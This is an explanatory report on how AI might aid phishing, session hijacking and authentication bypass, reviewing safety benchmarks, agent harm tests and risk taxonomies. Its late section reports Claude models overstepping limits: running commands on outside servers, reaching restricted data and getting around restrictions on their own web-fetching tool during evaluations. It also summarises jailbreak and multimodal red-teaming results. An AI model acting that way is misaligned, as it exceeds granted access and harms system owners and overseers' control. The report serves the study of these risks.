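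Here more information made the emails more convincing, while in Braunschweig the people with the most public information clicked least. The two results are compatible because Francia and colleagues got their details from the participants themselves, so most were right, whereas the Braunschweig models had to extract them from web pages and sometimes mixed up people with similar names. Participants in the ratings study also said that wrong or vague details and requests through unusual channels made them suspicious. So more information helps an attacker only if it's accurate and suits the request. Still, people who know they are judging phishing pay more attention than people clearing an inbox, so the ratings are better for comparing emails than for predicting clicks.

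Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes a test without human participants. Llama models talked with an invented victim, played by the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and tried to trick the victim into compromising security. The same version judged whether each attempt had worked. By its judgement, the 70-billion-parameter model succeeded in 24% of attempts and the 405-billion-parameter model in 14%.

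Those percentages come from simulated victims, so they don't measure how often real people would click. A simulated victim has no deadline to meet or money to lose, and how easily it gives in depends on which model plays it and what instructions that model received. The judge can also be wrong. The smaller model did better than one nearly six times its size, which is odd and may be partly because the smaller model also served as its own victim and judge. A developer could still use such a test to check whether a new version of a model has become more manipulative, provided that the victim and judge stay the same.

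The later paper *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) puts the victim in a more realistic setting, a simulated email network where AI agents carry on ordinary correspondence. Attackers send phishing emails from accounts inside the network, about eight for every hundred legitimate emails. An attack succeeds if the simulated recipient clicks a link or opens an attachment.

The researchers used a score called AUC to measure how well the simulated recipients told phishing emails from legitimate ones. AUC is roughly the chance that a recipient finds a randomly chosen phishing email more suspicious than a randomly chosen legitimate one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The recipients scored between about 0.73 and 0.87, depending on how the attacker chose targets and how much earlier correspondence it had. Simulations like this let researchers compare attack strategies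 without deceiving anybody. To estimate how many employees would click, researchers would first have to check the simulated decisions against real ones.

### Session hijacking

When a customer logs in to a bank's website, the site usually gives the browser a small piece of data called a session cookie. The browser sends the cookie with each later request so the customer doesn't have to log in again on every page. The site may mistake anyone else who sends a valid copy for the same customer.

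MITRE's *Steal Web Session Cookie* (2019) describes how attackers steal session cookies to get into websites and online services "as an authenticated user without needing credentials". A stolen cookie can defeat some forms of multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to the customer's phone, because it is proof that the customer has already logged in and entered the code. Cookies can also stay valid for a long time, even when nobody is using the site.

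ATT&CK has a separate entry for attackers who work inside the victim's browser. According to MITRE's *Browser Session Hijacking*, they use flaws or ordinary functions of the browser to change content, alter what the user does or intercept information. MITRE classes this as data collection and notes that it can give an attacker access to internal websites that the victim's browser can reach. Both techniques depend on a login that somebody else made. A copied cookie may turn up on an unfamiliar device, which the bank can notice, while an attacker inside the customer's browser appears to be on the customer's usual computer.

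A model could help by writing a program that collects session data, or a message that persuades someone to install it. It is unclear how much this helps attackers, because they managed without models for years. MITRE's entry on stolen cookies lists thirty examples of groups, programs and campaigns, some from before 2020, and mentions free tools for the purpose. Someone who can download a working tool gains little from a model that writes another. A model might help more with adapting the tool or fixing it when it fails, but someone would have to measure that separately.

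The defences differ from those against password theft. MITRE recommends physical security keys that check the website's address at login and won't complete a login through an impostor site. They protect against both the copied bank page and an attacker who relays the login to the real bank to capture the cookie, but not against malware that later copies the cookie from the customer's computer. For that, MITRE suggests accepting logins only from trusted devices, regularly deleting long-lived cookies and watching for impossible travel, such as activity on one account in two distant countries within an hour. Shorter sessions also limit the damage, but customers then have to log in more often.

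For session hijacking, researchers have no obvious equivalent of the click rate. Most of what happens after the lure is technical, so a trial would have to compare how people perform the same task with and without a model in an isolated system. MITRE's catalogue records which methods attackers have used, but its thirty examples include no estimate of what AI contributed.

Another MITRE entry, *Steal Web Session Cookie* for AI-enabled systems, does connect cookie theft with AI, but the AI system is the target. It covers stolen logins to chat services, agents and the control panels companies use to manage models. A stolen login could expose private conversations and any business tools connected to the account.

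### Authentication bypass

CWE splits authentication bypass across several entries. The broadest is improper authentication, which MITRE applies to a product that does not prove, or does not sufficiently prove, that a claimed identity is correct. The definition covers a login page that accepts a badly forged credential and would also cover a face check that accepts a fabricated video.

A narrower entry, MITRE's *Missing Authentication for Critical Function*, covers products that don't check a user's identity where they need to. The bank might protect its main login page but forget to protect an old page for changing customers' addresses. Anyone who found that page could use it without stealing or guessing login details.

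Missing authentication is a common weakness. CIRCL's *Missing Authentication for Critical Function*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, links it to 3,485 vulnerability records. One of them concerns an internet-connected pet feeder whose software let outsiders change its settings and start an upgrade. The count covers reported flaws, so it does not show how many were attacked or whether a model helped to find them.

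Logging in with a phished password is not authentication bypass, because the attacker has passed the check. Solving a CAPTCHA is not authentication bypass either, because a CAPTCHA does not verify the visitor's identity.

A model would help most here by reading a program's source code and pointing out functions that run before the program has established who the user is. The bank's own developers would want the same analysis and, unlike most outsiders, they have the code. Linder and colleagues rate this kind of analysis as only a minimal contribution to an attack, but that rating fits a missing check poorly, since an attacker who learns of an unguarded page may need little more than its address.

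User training does almost nothing against this kind of attack, because the attacker doesn't need to deceive a user. Multi-factor authentication doesn't help either if the vulnerable function doesn't require it. The remedy is to fix the software and test that every sensitive function has a proper access check before an attacker finds one that doesn't.

AI's contribution is harder to measure here than in phishing. Neither MITRE's definitions nor CIRCL's count separates flaws that people found with a model from those they found without one. A fair trial would give testers of similar skill the same software, let half of them use a model, and count the genuine flaws each group found in a fixed time. It would also have to count false reports, because they take time to check. If a model lists fifty suspicious functions and only two are unguarded, someone has to rule out the other 48.

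## What do images, audio and screen control add?

A model can write a phishing email or find an unguarded function in a bank's software using text alone. Images, audio and screen control add to the risk in three ways. A user can divide a request between a picture and a sentence so that neither looks harmful on its own. A model can produce a fake face, voice or web page that may deceive a person or an automated identity check. And an agent that reads and operates a screen can carry out a task that a chatbot could only describe. Researchers have studied images far more than audio, and the main tests with images don't run the code that models write.

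### Harm split between a picture and a sentence

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a company's staff badge and asks for the same card with a different name and portrait. On their own, the photo is harmless and the text describes a common edit, but together they amount to a request for a forged pass. A filter that checks text and images separately could easily approve both.

Many harmful requests with pictures are simpler than this, because the text or the picture alone reveals the harm. For example, someone might photograph a written plan for stealing passwords and ask for help with the first step. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) use separate tasks for unsafe text, unsafe images, both together, and parts that become unsafe only when combined. They also judge each response twice, once by itself and once alongside the user's intent. That would suit code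 such as the copied login page, but none of their six main categories is cybersecurity.

*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark that included malware, paired each of 1,680 questions in 13 areas with three pictures and tested 12 models that read images. It measured the harmful-response rate, often called the attack success rate, which is the share of test requests that draw a response judged harmful. On malware questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, had a rate of 26.32% with text alone and 70.45% with the most effective kind of picture. Another kind of picture lowered the rate to 20.45%, so adding an image did not always weaken the model's safeguards.

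The comparison with text alone is less precise than the decimals suggest. There were only 44 malware questions, and 70.45% is 31 of them. But 26.32% of 44 is 11.58, so the text-only rate must come from a different number of questions or a different way of counting. The average across all 13 areas is even less useful here because it includes legal, financial and health advice. LLaVA's text-only rates in those areas ran from 79% to 92%, and giving health advice is a very different failure from writing malware.

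The study is now mainly of historical interest. It showed that a language model trained to refuse harmful text could become much less likely to refuse harmful requests once it could also read images. Liu and colleagues suggest this happened because the training that connected images to the language model usually contained no safety examples. They also found that simply instructing models to refuse malicious questions significantly reduced the rate of harmful responses.

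A flaw in many later tests can make models look better at handling images than they are. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier benchmarks and describes a problem called visual leakage, in which unsafe text dominates the result of a test meant to cover both images and text. The model can refuse such a request without looking at the image. The copied bank page has this problem because the user asks in words for a page that collects passwords, so a refusal would show that the model understood the sentence but not whether it understood the image.

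This is a serious objection to using such tests as evidence about images, though they still measure whether a model refuses the request. Researchers can address it by keeping the text harmless, so the model has to read the picture to recognise the harm. They can also repeat an existing test without the pictures. If the model refuses just as often, the pictures probably contributed little.

### Seven combinations of input and output

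Lee and colleagues tested 15 models, most of which can both read and produce images. Their 6,802 test cases cover seven combinations of input and output. They described a harmful result, such as a particular picture or piece of text, then wrote a different request for each combination that could produce it. The test cases cover 781 harmful images, with four requests each, and 1,226 harmful texts, with three each. Two expert reviewers had to approve every set of requests, and a third settled disagreements.

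The table gives the harmful-response rates for the two commercial systems, both released in 2025 and since replaced by newer models.

| What the model received | What it produced | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 6.2% | 36.4% |
| An image containing the request | Text | 5.5% | 26.5% |
| An image and text | Text | 12.7% | 36.0% |
| Text | An image | 26.4% | 44.0% |
| An image and text | An edited image | 29.0% | 51.6% |
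| Two images and text | A combined image | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| A series of four requests | An image edited in stages | 31.3% | 53.9% |

GPT-5 produced harmful images much more often than harmful text. Lee and colleagues conclude that developers have made text output safer than image output. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the form of the output. The text and image requests led to different harmful results, in partly different categories, so the subject changed too. The Gemini figures also come from two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro for text and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for images.

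The three text-output tasks can be compared more directly, because their requests were all for the same harmful texts. GPT-5's rate roughly doubled when the request combined an image with text, but it was the only one of the 13 models that produced text to have a higher rate on combined requests than on text alone. Gemini's rate was practically the same, and the open models all had somewhat lower rates on combined requests.

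That is weak evidence that images made the open models safer, because a model that doesn't understand the picture may also give a harmless answer. Show-o, a small open model, had a harmful-response rate of 0.0% when the whole request was in an image. Its average risk rating was exactly 1, the score for a harmless answer, while a refusal scores 0. So Show-o apparently didn't refuse these requests and most likely couldn't read them. Its successor, Show-o2, had a rate of 13.2% on the same task. On requests combining an image with text, the rate was 39.9% for Show-o2 and 5.3% for Show-o. Lee and colleagues attribute part of the increase to a different underlying language model. A developer that improves a model's ability to interpret images should therefore expect to test its safeguards again.

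### How reliable the judges were

Three AI models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 nano and Qwen2.5-VL-72B) each judged whether every response was harmful and rated its risk from 0 to 3. Lee and colleagues averaged the results and compared them with ratings by three people on a subset of up to 3,540 responses. Across 20 pairings of a model and a task, the average human and AI ratings had a correlation of 0.962, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect proportion.

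The AI judges were good at showing which models and tasks were riskier, but they were less strict than people when rating GPT-5's text responses. For its responses to requests combining an image with text, people gave an average risk rating of 1.11, while the AI judges' averages ranged from 0.66 to 0.77. People were also stricter than all three AI judges on GPT-5's other text responses. The published rates for GPT-5's text may therefore be too low by human standards.

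The AI judges also disagreed with one another. GPT-5's rate of 12.7% on combined requests is the average of 5.1% according to Gemini, 9.5% according to Qwen and 23.5% according to GPT-5 nano. The strictest judge was thus a smaller model from GPT-5's own family, which is some evidence against the reasonable concern that judges favour related models. All three judges found GPT-5's rate roughly twice as high on combined requests as on text alone, so that finding is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

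### What the pooled rates say about malicious code

The rates in the table pool many kinds of harm, including violence, hatred and sexual content. Cybersecurity is one of nine categories for text output. Lee and colleagues wrote 120 harmful results for it, each with three kinds of request, which makes 360 of the 6,802 cases. Image output has no cybersecurity category, so GPT-5's rates of 26.4% to 34.8% on image-output tasks don't cover requests for malicious code.

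The benchmark's cybersecurity rules have two parts. The first, on malware, bars a model from providing runnable malicious code or working attacks, or adapting a tool to a particular target, but lets it explain defensive concepts and help with safe laboratory exercises that use inert code. The second bars explanations of how to avoid detection or keep access to a compromised system, but allows general discussion of detection, logging and software updates. The benchmark therefore covers both code requests and knowledge requests in Young and Moody's sense, though an overall cybersecurity rate would mix the two.

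It would also leave out most phishing. An email that impersonates a bank to obtain money or account access falls under economic harm, and forged official emails fall under forgery and manipulation. The description of the cybersecurity category mentions social engineering, but neither of the category's two parts covers it. Someone who wanted a figure for this whole risk category would have to pick the relevant cases out of several parts of the benchmark.

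Lee and colleagues chart results by category, averaged over GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and the open model OmniGen2. Illicit and dangerous content had among the highest rates, while the models did relatively well on sexual and disturbing content. The text gives no separate percentage for cybersecurity, but the paper's other numbers put an upper limit on GPT-5's rate.

The average for the text results gives each of the nine categories equal weight. For GPT-5's text-only task, the average rate was 6.2%, and the standard deviation across categories, a measure of spread, was 0.39 times that, or about 2.4 percentage points. No value in a group of nine can lie more than √8, or about 2.8, standard deviations from the group's average, so GPT-5's cybersecurity rate on text-only requests was at most about 13%. The same calculation gives a maximum of about 23% for requests that combined an image with text.

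These maximums assume that the spread was calculated over the nine categories, and they depend on the AI judges' decisions. The actual rates could have been anywhere below them. Even so, they rule out a model that wrote malware for most people who asked despite a low average.

### Synthetic faces and voices

When a customer opens a bank account online, the bank may ask for a photo of an identity document and a short video of the customer's face. The video is meant to show that a live person is present, which is called a liveness check. If a criminal submits a forged document or a synthetic face and the system accepts it, the criminal has bypassed authentication. A synthetic voice that persuades an employee to reset a password is closer to phishing, since it deceives a person.

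Image generators could help with the forged document. The UniSAFE rules bar realistic passports and identity cards under forgery, a separate category from cybersecurity. Image output has seven categories, and document forgery is one of two parts of the forgery category, so it contributes only a fourteenth of each image-output score. A model could therefore become much better at refusing to forge passports with little effect on its overall rate.

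Good public figures on real attacks are scarce, and the most specific ones come from companies that sell identity checks. *Deepfake fraud attacks rise 180% as identity checks fail* (Lagonsin, 2026) cites LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which says that deepfake fraud attacks rose by 180% in a year and that one in every 100 failed identity checks now involves a deepfake document, image or liveness video. Entrust's *Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise* (2025) links deepfakes to one in five biometric fraud attempts, meaning attempts to cheat checks of physical features such as a face.

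One in 100 and one in five can both be right, because the companies divided by different totals. One company used failed identity checks, which can include honest customers with blurred photos or expired documents as well as criminals with ordinary forgeries. The other used biometric fraud attempts, a much narrower group. Neither figure is the share of all customers who are fake, and a headline that omits the total could make the problem look twenty times larger or smaller.

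A count of failed checks also misses every deepfake that passed, so it doesn't show how often deepfakes succeed. The count can rise because a company improved its detector, even if the number of attacks stays the same. It can also fall when criminals make better fakes and more of them get through. A 180% increase may therefore reflect more attacks, better detection or both. It also doesn't show whether the criminals used a general multimodal model or a specialised face-swapping program, so it provides little evidence about whether safeguards on general models would help.

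The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) predicts wider access to advanced AI tools, more convincing face swaps and more injection attacks over the following 12 to 15 months. These injection attacks feed an identity check false footage in place of a real camera's recording. Entrust says they rose by 40% in a year. They are unrelated to prompt injection, which targets an AI model.

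The World Economic Forum recommends better detection of synthetic media and injected footage, and monitoring that compares signals from several channels. A bank might notice that a convincing face comes with a device or pattern of behaviour it has already linked to fraud. This seems wiser than relying on a detector alone, because a better fake face doesn't make the other signals look normal. Safeguards on a model can't replace these checks, since they don't affect a criminal who uses a different program.

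There is even less evidence about voices. The LexisNexis figure covers documents, images and video. Lee and colleagues tested only text and images and suggest audio for future research, while Peng and colleagues' benchmark covers only models that work with images and text. Neither benchmark tests whether a model would imitate a manager's voice on request, or refuse a spoken request as reliably as a typed one.

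### Agents that operate a screen

Because agents can act, tests can measure whether an agent finished a harmful task as well as whether it agreed to try.

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) describes 104 harmful tasks written by experts and run on an isolated system. They include disabling firewalls, leaking confidential information and installing backdoors, which give an attacker a hidden way back into a computer. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out about 90% of the tasks without any special effort by the researchers to get past its safeguards. It completed 5 percentage points more than the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, although newer models had looked safer on earlier tests. The researchers also found that an agent's unsafe actions were significantly harder to monitor than a chatbot's unsafe answers.

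That is a high rate for tasks that clearly fall within this risk category, and it is more direct evidence than a judge's opinion of a written answer. But it doesn't show how much seeing the screen adds. An agent could disable a firewall by clicking through a settings menu or by typing a command, and typing a command needs no images. A fair comparison would give the same agent the same tasks with and without access to the screen. The tasks also ran in a test environment, with no security team that might notice a firewall going down.

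Screen control matters more when information is scattered over several windows. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong et al., 2026) contains 600 tasks in which the instruction and each screen are harmless on their own but lead to harm in combination. For example, an agent might connect a fact about a person in one program with a fact about an item in another in a way that hurts the person. Agents carried out the harm in up to 92% of runs, but they declined when the user stated the same harm in a single sentence.

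The agents did open the pages with the decisive facts, so missing information wasn't the main cause. Zhou and colleagues also found that a warning stopped the agents far more often when it was in the user's instruction than when it was on the screen. This suggests that safeguards that work on typed requests may work less well on what an agent sees during a task, which would be a problem for any organisation that relies on on-screen warnings to restrain agents.

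However, the 92% is the highest result, and the tasks represent ordinary work that goes wrong. They aren't misuse, because the user gives a legitimate instruction and may not know about the harm. A criminal could in principle exploit the same weakness by giving an agent an innocent-looking task and leaving the harmful details on different screens, but the experiment did not measure how well that would work for malware or stolen accounts.

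### Image tests and coding tests rarely meet

Two bodies of research bear on whether a picture makes a model more likely to write working malware, but they barely overlap. Young and Moody's review of thirteen collections of requests for malicious code excludes multimodal collections as beyond its scope. It sorts the requests into five types, none of which involves a picture: written descriptions, existing code, conversations over several turns, tasks for agents, and requests to a service that writes and runs code.

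The benchmarks with pictures have the opposite limitation, because none of them set out to test whether code worked. Liu, Lee and Peng, each with colleagues, all used AI models to judge responses. A judge that reads a program may mistake broken code for a working attack, or overlook the harmful part of a program that looks ordinary. Lee and colleagues also limited text responses to 1,024 tokens (the pieces of words that models process), or roughly a hundred lines of code. A short malicious script would fit within that limit, but a longer program would be cut off.

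Researchers could close much of this gap with a fairly simple experiment. They would write each coding request in three versions: text alone, text with an irrelevant picture, and text with an essential part of the meaning in the picture. They would then run the resulting programs on an isolated system and separately count refusals, programs that fail and programs that do what the user asked. The irrelevant picture would show whether simply adding an image changes the result. Legitimate requests in the same three versions would show whether a model that refuses more malware requests also refuses more legitimate ones, such as those from web designers who upload a login page.

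## How do risk taxonomies define and place these harms?

An experiment like that needs an agreed list of harmful coding requests, but the published lists disagree about what to include, partly because they serve different purposes. Filter designers sort requests, because a filter has to label one request or response, usually before anyone has been hurt. Planners sort risks, and security teams dealing with an attack sort incidents. The user's prompt for the copied bank login page is a request, and an incident occurs only when somebody uses the page against customers.

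### Lists that sort requests and responses

To create requests for testing multimodal models, Ying and colleagues started from developers' usage policies and asked ten language models which kinds of request they normally refuse, and why. They merged the answers into eight broad categories and 23 narrower ones, with 100 test requests for each of the 23. Four of the narrower categories fall under cybersecurity: penetration testing, vulnerability exploitation, malware generation and hardware security. The malware entry bars malicious code because it "could be used to harm systems or data", but gives no criteria for recognising it.

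Prompting models to list what they refuse is a quick way to get a broad list, but it means the models are judged partly against their own existing behavior. If developers had all overlooked some kind of misuse, the list would probably omit it too. The resulting list has no separate entry for phishing, though it includes "fraudulent activities" outside cybersecurity.

Kang and colleagues based their taxonomy on published policies. They used an AI agent to collect more than 150 policy documents and GPT-4o to extract over 1,000 safety rules from them, grouped into more than 400 risk categories. Their cybersecurity domain, which groups phishing with malware, draws on MITRE and NIST, among others. A separate code generation domain covers programs that are insecure or biased rather than malicious. The advantage of this approach is that an organisation can trace each rule to an adopted policy. However,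 the policies' gaps and overlaps carry over to the rules, and a policy written for a company's staff may not suit a chatbot.

*SingGuard-NSFA* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, describes a family of filters for agents and a taxonomy of 185 kinds of risk, 160 for users' requests and 25 for models' responses. The taxonomy leaves out violence and pornography because it focuses on what an agent does to systems and data. Its domain "Malicious Code & Cyberattack" covers requests for "malware generation, exploit development, or step-by-step cyberattack procedures". It therefore includes both code requests and knowledge requests, which Young and Moody keep apart.

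Li and colleagues also match each domain to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and they file Malicious Code & Cyberattack under integrity alone. This is hard to defend, because the domain includes programs that steal saved passwords, which breach confidentiality, and attacks that flood a website with traffic, which reduce availability. Malicious code also appears in a domain for model responses, "Hazardous Action Generation", which they match to all three properties. A password stealer is therefore classed as a threat to integrity alone when a user asks for it, but to all three properties when the model supplies it. A filter can still block the request, but anyone who used these labels to count threats to confidentiality would miss many of them.

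### Lists that sort risks and incidents

The broadest collection is the AI Risk Repository. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes how it brings together more than 1,700 risks from 74 existing frameworks, in seven domains and 24 subdomains. Cyber misuse falls in the domain for malicious actors. Subdomain 4.3 covers using AI "to develop cyber weapons (e.g., coding cheaper, more effective malware)", and it also covers physical weapons and mass harm. Fraud and scams have their own subdomain, 4.2. (Older copies number these two the other way round, so a reference to "4.2" needs a date.)

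The repository also sorts every risk by cause. It records whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the model's release. The login page would be classed as an intentional human act after release. These labels are useful because they separate what happened from who wanted it to happen, and most of the other taxonomies combine the two.

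*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 goals that an attacker on an AI system might have, with 40 techniques for reaching them. A separate list contains 25 types of harmful content that a model might receive or produce, two of which concern cybersecurity. "Malware and Exploits" covers "malicious code designed to compromise computer systems", such as viruses and ransomware. "Cyber Abuse" is broader and includes technical guidance on unauthorised access, credential theft, authentication bypass and social engineering.

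Sophos classifies incidents and aims for labels that a security team can apply quickly when an attack comes in. Within malicious use of AI, it grades attacks by how much the AI does. In "AI-generated" attacks, a model makes something such as a program, a website or a lure, and a person does the rest. "AI-augmented" attacks use a model while the attack is running, for example to swap faces in a live video call. In "AI-orchestrated" attacks, a person sets the goal and an agent handles the steps. The grades matter because defenders can still catch a finished program or website with their existing tools, but an attack that a model partly composes as it runs is harder to recognise.

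### Is AI the tool or the target?

Sophos separates malicious use of AI from malicious targeting of AI. The MIT repository makes a similar division, placing attacks on AI systems in subdomain 2.2, under privacy and security, and malicious actors in domain 4. Cisco does much the same with its two lists, one for threats and one for harmful content. If a stranger persuades a company's AI agent that he is an administrator, he has attacked an AI system, so the case belongs on the list of threats. Asking a chatbot how to get past another company's login check is a request for harmful content and belongs under Cyber Abuse. Both cases involve false or missing proof of identity, but different people have to fix them.

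There is also a reasonable argument for keeping the two together. Chang and colleagues point out that attackers combine them, for instance by jailbreaking a model to make it write malware. A team that tests only whether its model resists jailbreaks may never check whether the resulting code is dangerous. Chang and colleagues therefore recommend testing each jailbreak method against each type of harmful content.

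Li and colleagues handle the combination well. They define one request domain, prompt injection and jailbreaking, by the technique a person uses, and the other four by what the person is trying to achieve. A request can carry several labels, so a jailbreak aimed at getting ransomware would count as both a jailbreak and malicious code. This keeps the distinction between defeating a model's safeguards and harming someone else's system, even when one request involves both.

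Some incidents don't fit neatly into Sophos's division between malicious use and malicious targeting. Sophos classifies the hijacking of a company's AI workflow as malicious use because the workflow then delivers harmful content to users, although the AI system is also a target. It classifies fake download pages for popular AI tools as malicious targeting, although the criminals attack people who want the tools and may never use or attack a model. The division still works for most incidents, but a count based on it would need a rule for cases like these, preferably based on whose system or data was harmed.

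### Is phishing a cyberattack or a fraud?

Taxonomies place phishing in different categories. Kang and colleagues put phishing under cybersecurity and fraud under finance. Li and colleagues list phishing and social engineering under Malicious Code & Cyberattack. The MIT repository has no specific entry for phishing, but its fraud subdomain covers impersonation for illegitimate financial benefit, which fits most phishing of bank customers better than "cyber weapons" does. Chang and colleagues list social engineering under Cyber Abuse and "Scams and Deception" in a separate group. UniSAFE, a benchmark by Lee and colleagues, puts phishing emails under economic harm, which is closer to fraud than to cybersecurity.

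Phishing can be classed as a cyberattack in a risk taxonomy because it is one of the most common ways to break into a system, and security teams usually respond to it. It can also be classed as fraud because it works by deceiving people. A phishing email may contain no code at all, and a model that refuses to write malware may still write a persuasive letter that appears to come from a bank.

Allowing two labels for a case is better than requiring one. A single-label taxonomy could compromise by classifying cases by what the victim gives up, so that a stolen password counts as cyber and a stolen payment as fraud. But a case that begins with a copied login page would then change category when the thief logs in and moves the money.

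The label a taxonomy uses affects its totals. A count of risks in MIT's subdomain 4.3 would leave out most bank phishing, while a count of requests in Li and colleagues' cyber domain would include it. The table shows where the copied login page would go in five of the taxonomies.

| Taxonomy | What it sorts | Where the login page goes | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Requests | Probably fraudulent activities | No phishing entry, and the page doesn't damage a device |
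| Li and colleagues | Requests and responses | Malicious Code & Cyberattack | The phishing entry extends to forged bank pages |
| Chang and colleagues | Threats to AI, and harmful content | Cyber Abuse, or Scams and Deception | It is social engineering and also a scam |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Risks | 4.2, fraud and scams | The user impersonates a bank for gain |
| Sophos | Incidents | Malicious use, AI-generated site | A model made the page and a person deploys it |

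Only Li and colleagues clearly place these harms in a cyber category. Sophos sorts by how the criminal used AI, which avoids the dispute but means the same label would also fit a fake shop that never delivers its goods.

A small change to the case can change its category. If the page also installed a program that copied session cookies from the customer's browser, that program could be classed as malware under every taxonomy in the table. Li and colleagues' entry for credential-stealing malware covers browser cookies as well as passwords, so it would include some session-hijacking tools. If the criminal instead used a live face swap to pass the bank's identity check, Sophos would call it AI-augmented impersonation, while Cisco's Cyber Abuse category covers guidance on authentication bypass.

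### Should penetration testing be barred?

Ying and colleagues rule out any guidance on penetration testing because "it involves unauthorized access and potential security risks". This reason is mistaken, since a penetration test is by definition done with the owner's permission. Their hardware entry is similarly broad and rules out detailed guidance on hardware security, which would include advice on protecting a device.

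A better argument for the ban is that a model can't check whether a user has permission. Li and colleagues address this by counting a request for a complete attack plan as a jailbreak technique when the user presents it as a security exercise. They contrast it with a harmless request for a training course on common defences. Their rule depends on what the user asks for, so a tester can still get help with defence but not a full attack plan.

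The burden falls on people who do this work legitimately. Chang and colleagues warn that the line between education and enablement "can be subtle", and they want filters to allow legitimate security discussion while stopping weaponised content. That aim is more sensible, but whoever writes the filter still has to decide how to tell the two apart.

The choice can change a model's score a good deal. Penetration testing supplies 100 of Ying and colleagues' 400 cybersecurity requests. A model that helped with all of those and refused everything else would have a harmful-response rate of 25% in this category, even if every one of its answers would have been useful to a tester with a contract. (Ying and colleagues did choose the requests partly for harmfulness, so some of them may deserve a refusal from anyone.)

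### Does minor harm count?

Asking a model for a keylogger to spy on a flatmate is a request for malicious code by almost any definition, but it is hardly cyber weapon development. Such petty hacking has no obvious place in MIT's repository. Subdomain 4.3 names malware without setting a minimum severity, but it groups malware with chemical and nuclear weapons, and its title ends in "mass harm". The neighbouring fraud subdomain covers much less serious harms, including plagiarism by students.

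Setting a minimum level of harm makes sense for people who have to prioritize risks, because a list that gives a prank and an attack on a hospital one entry each is a poor guide to spending. Developers' capability thresholds, which determine when a model needs stronger protection, exclude small harms for this reason. A minimum is hard to apply in a filter, because the flatmate's keylogger would work just as well on an accountant's computer and the request may not mention either person.

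Kang and colleagues include violations of varying severity, and they found that filters resisted deliberate attempts to fool them better when the risk was severe. Testing only severe cases would therefore make the same filters look more robust. Recording severity alongside the category seems better than leaving small harms out, because readers could see the results for severe cases and for all cases.

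### An intrusion with no malicious user

All these taxonomies have trouble placing cases in which an AI system breaks into something on its own. Anthropic described such cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. It reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US federal, state and local agencies. Claude had run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached restricted data, and got around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages.

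Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Anthropic judged these cases much less severe than a group it had reported earlier. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in the earlier cases, Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests after being told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection.

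Some of the October cases look like the misuse in this category if judged by conduct alone, but they aren't misuse because there was no malicious user. If a person had used Claude to run commands on somebody else's server without permission, people would call it a cyberattack. The limits on the fetching tool are different because they restricted Claude and didn't protect a website. Getting around them was closer to defeating a safeguard than to defeating a security control.

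The cases can go in subdomain 7.1 of the MIT repository, which covers AI systems that act against the goals of their designers or users. They don't fit the domain for malicious actors, which requires "bad actors" with harmful purposes. The repository's causal labels are harder to apply. A risk counts as intentional if it is "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal". An agent that works around a restriction to finish its task arguably meets that definition, although Anthropic called the actions unintended. Anthropic was presumably referring to its own intentions, while the repository's definition can apply to the AI system's.

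Sophos's taxonomy has no good place for harms that occur without an attacker. Its malicious use category requires an attacker who uses AI, and its malicious targeting category requires one who attacks it. The nearest entry covers a coding agent that installs a tampered package while working, but someone must first have tampered with the package. Taxonomies that classify requests do no better when the request was innocent, because there is no harmful request to label. Applying Li and colleagues' taxonomy to the model's response could still catch a dangerous command, which is a good reason to check both requests and responses. NIST, NSA and CISA have the most suitable term, "uninstructed" action, because they wrote their definition for this situation.

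The problem also affects public counts. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, applies an earlier version of MIT's domains and lists 283 incidents under malicious actors and misuse and 261 under AI system safety, failures and limitations. Software assigned these labels. An intrusion like Claude's would fall under malicious actors and misuse if the software sorted by conduct, but under AI system safety if it sorted by cause. The 283 incidents aren't all cyberattacks, because the domain also covers disinformation and fraud.

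### How well can a filter apply a taxonomy?

A taxonomy for a filter is only useful if the filter can tell which requests belong in it. Li and colleagues trained four filters on theirs, ranging from 0.8 billion to 9 billion parameters, and measured them with a score called F1. It combines precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful items that the filter flags:

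F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A filter that flags one attack and misses a hundred others has perfect precision but very low recall, so its F1 is close to zero. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both fairly high.

Every version of the filter scored at least 94% on Li and colleagues' own tests, which contain 63,431 requests and 29,972 responses in 133 languages. The largest version scored 96.95% on requests and 98.31% on responses. Li and colleagues also adapted and translated 562 items from five public collections, producing 3,435 requests. On these, the largest version scored 91.29%, against 84.67% for the best competitor.

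The outside result is less impressive than it sounds because about two-thirds of those requests are harmful. A filter that flagged everything would have perfect recall and 67% precision, for an F1 of about 81%. The largest filter had 85.76% precision and 97.58% recall. Given the number of requests of each kind, these figures imply that it flagged about 375 of the 1,120 harmless requests, or one in three. It flagged only about 4% of the harmless requests in the researchers' own set. The best competitor did much worse on the outside set, flagging nearly three-quarters of the harmless requests.

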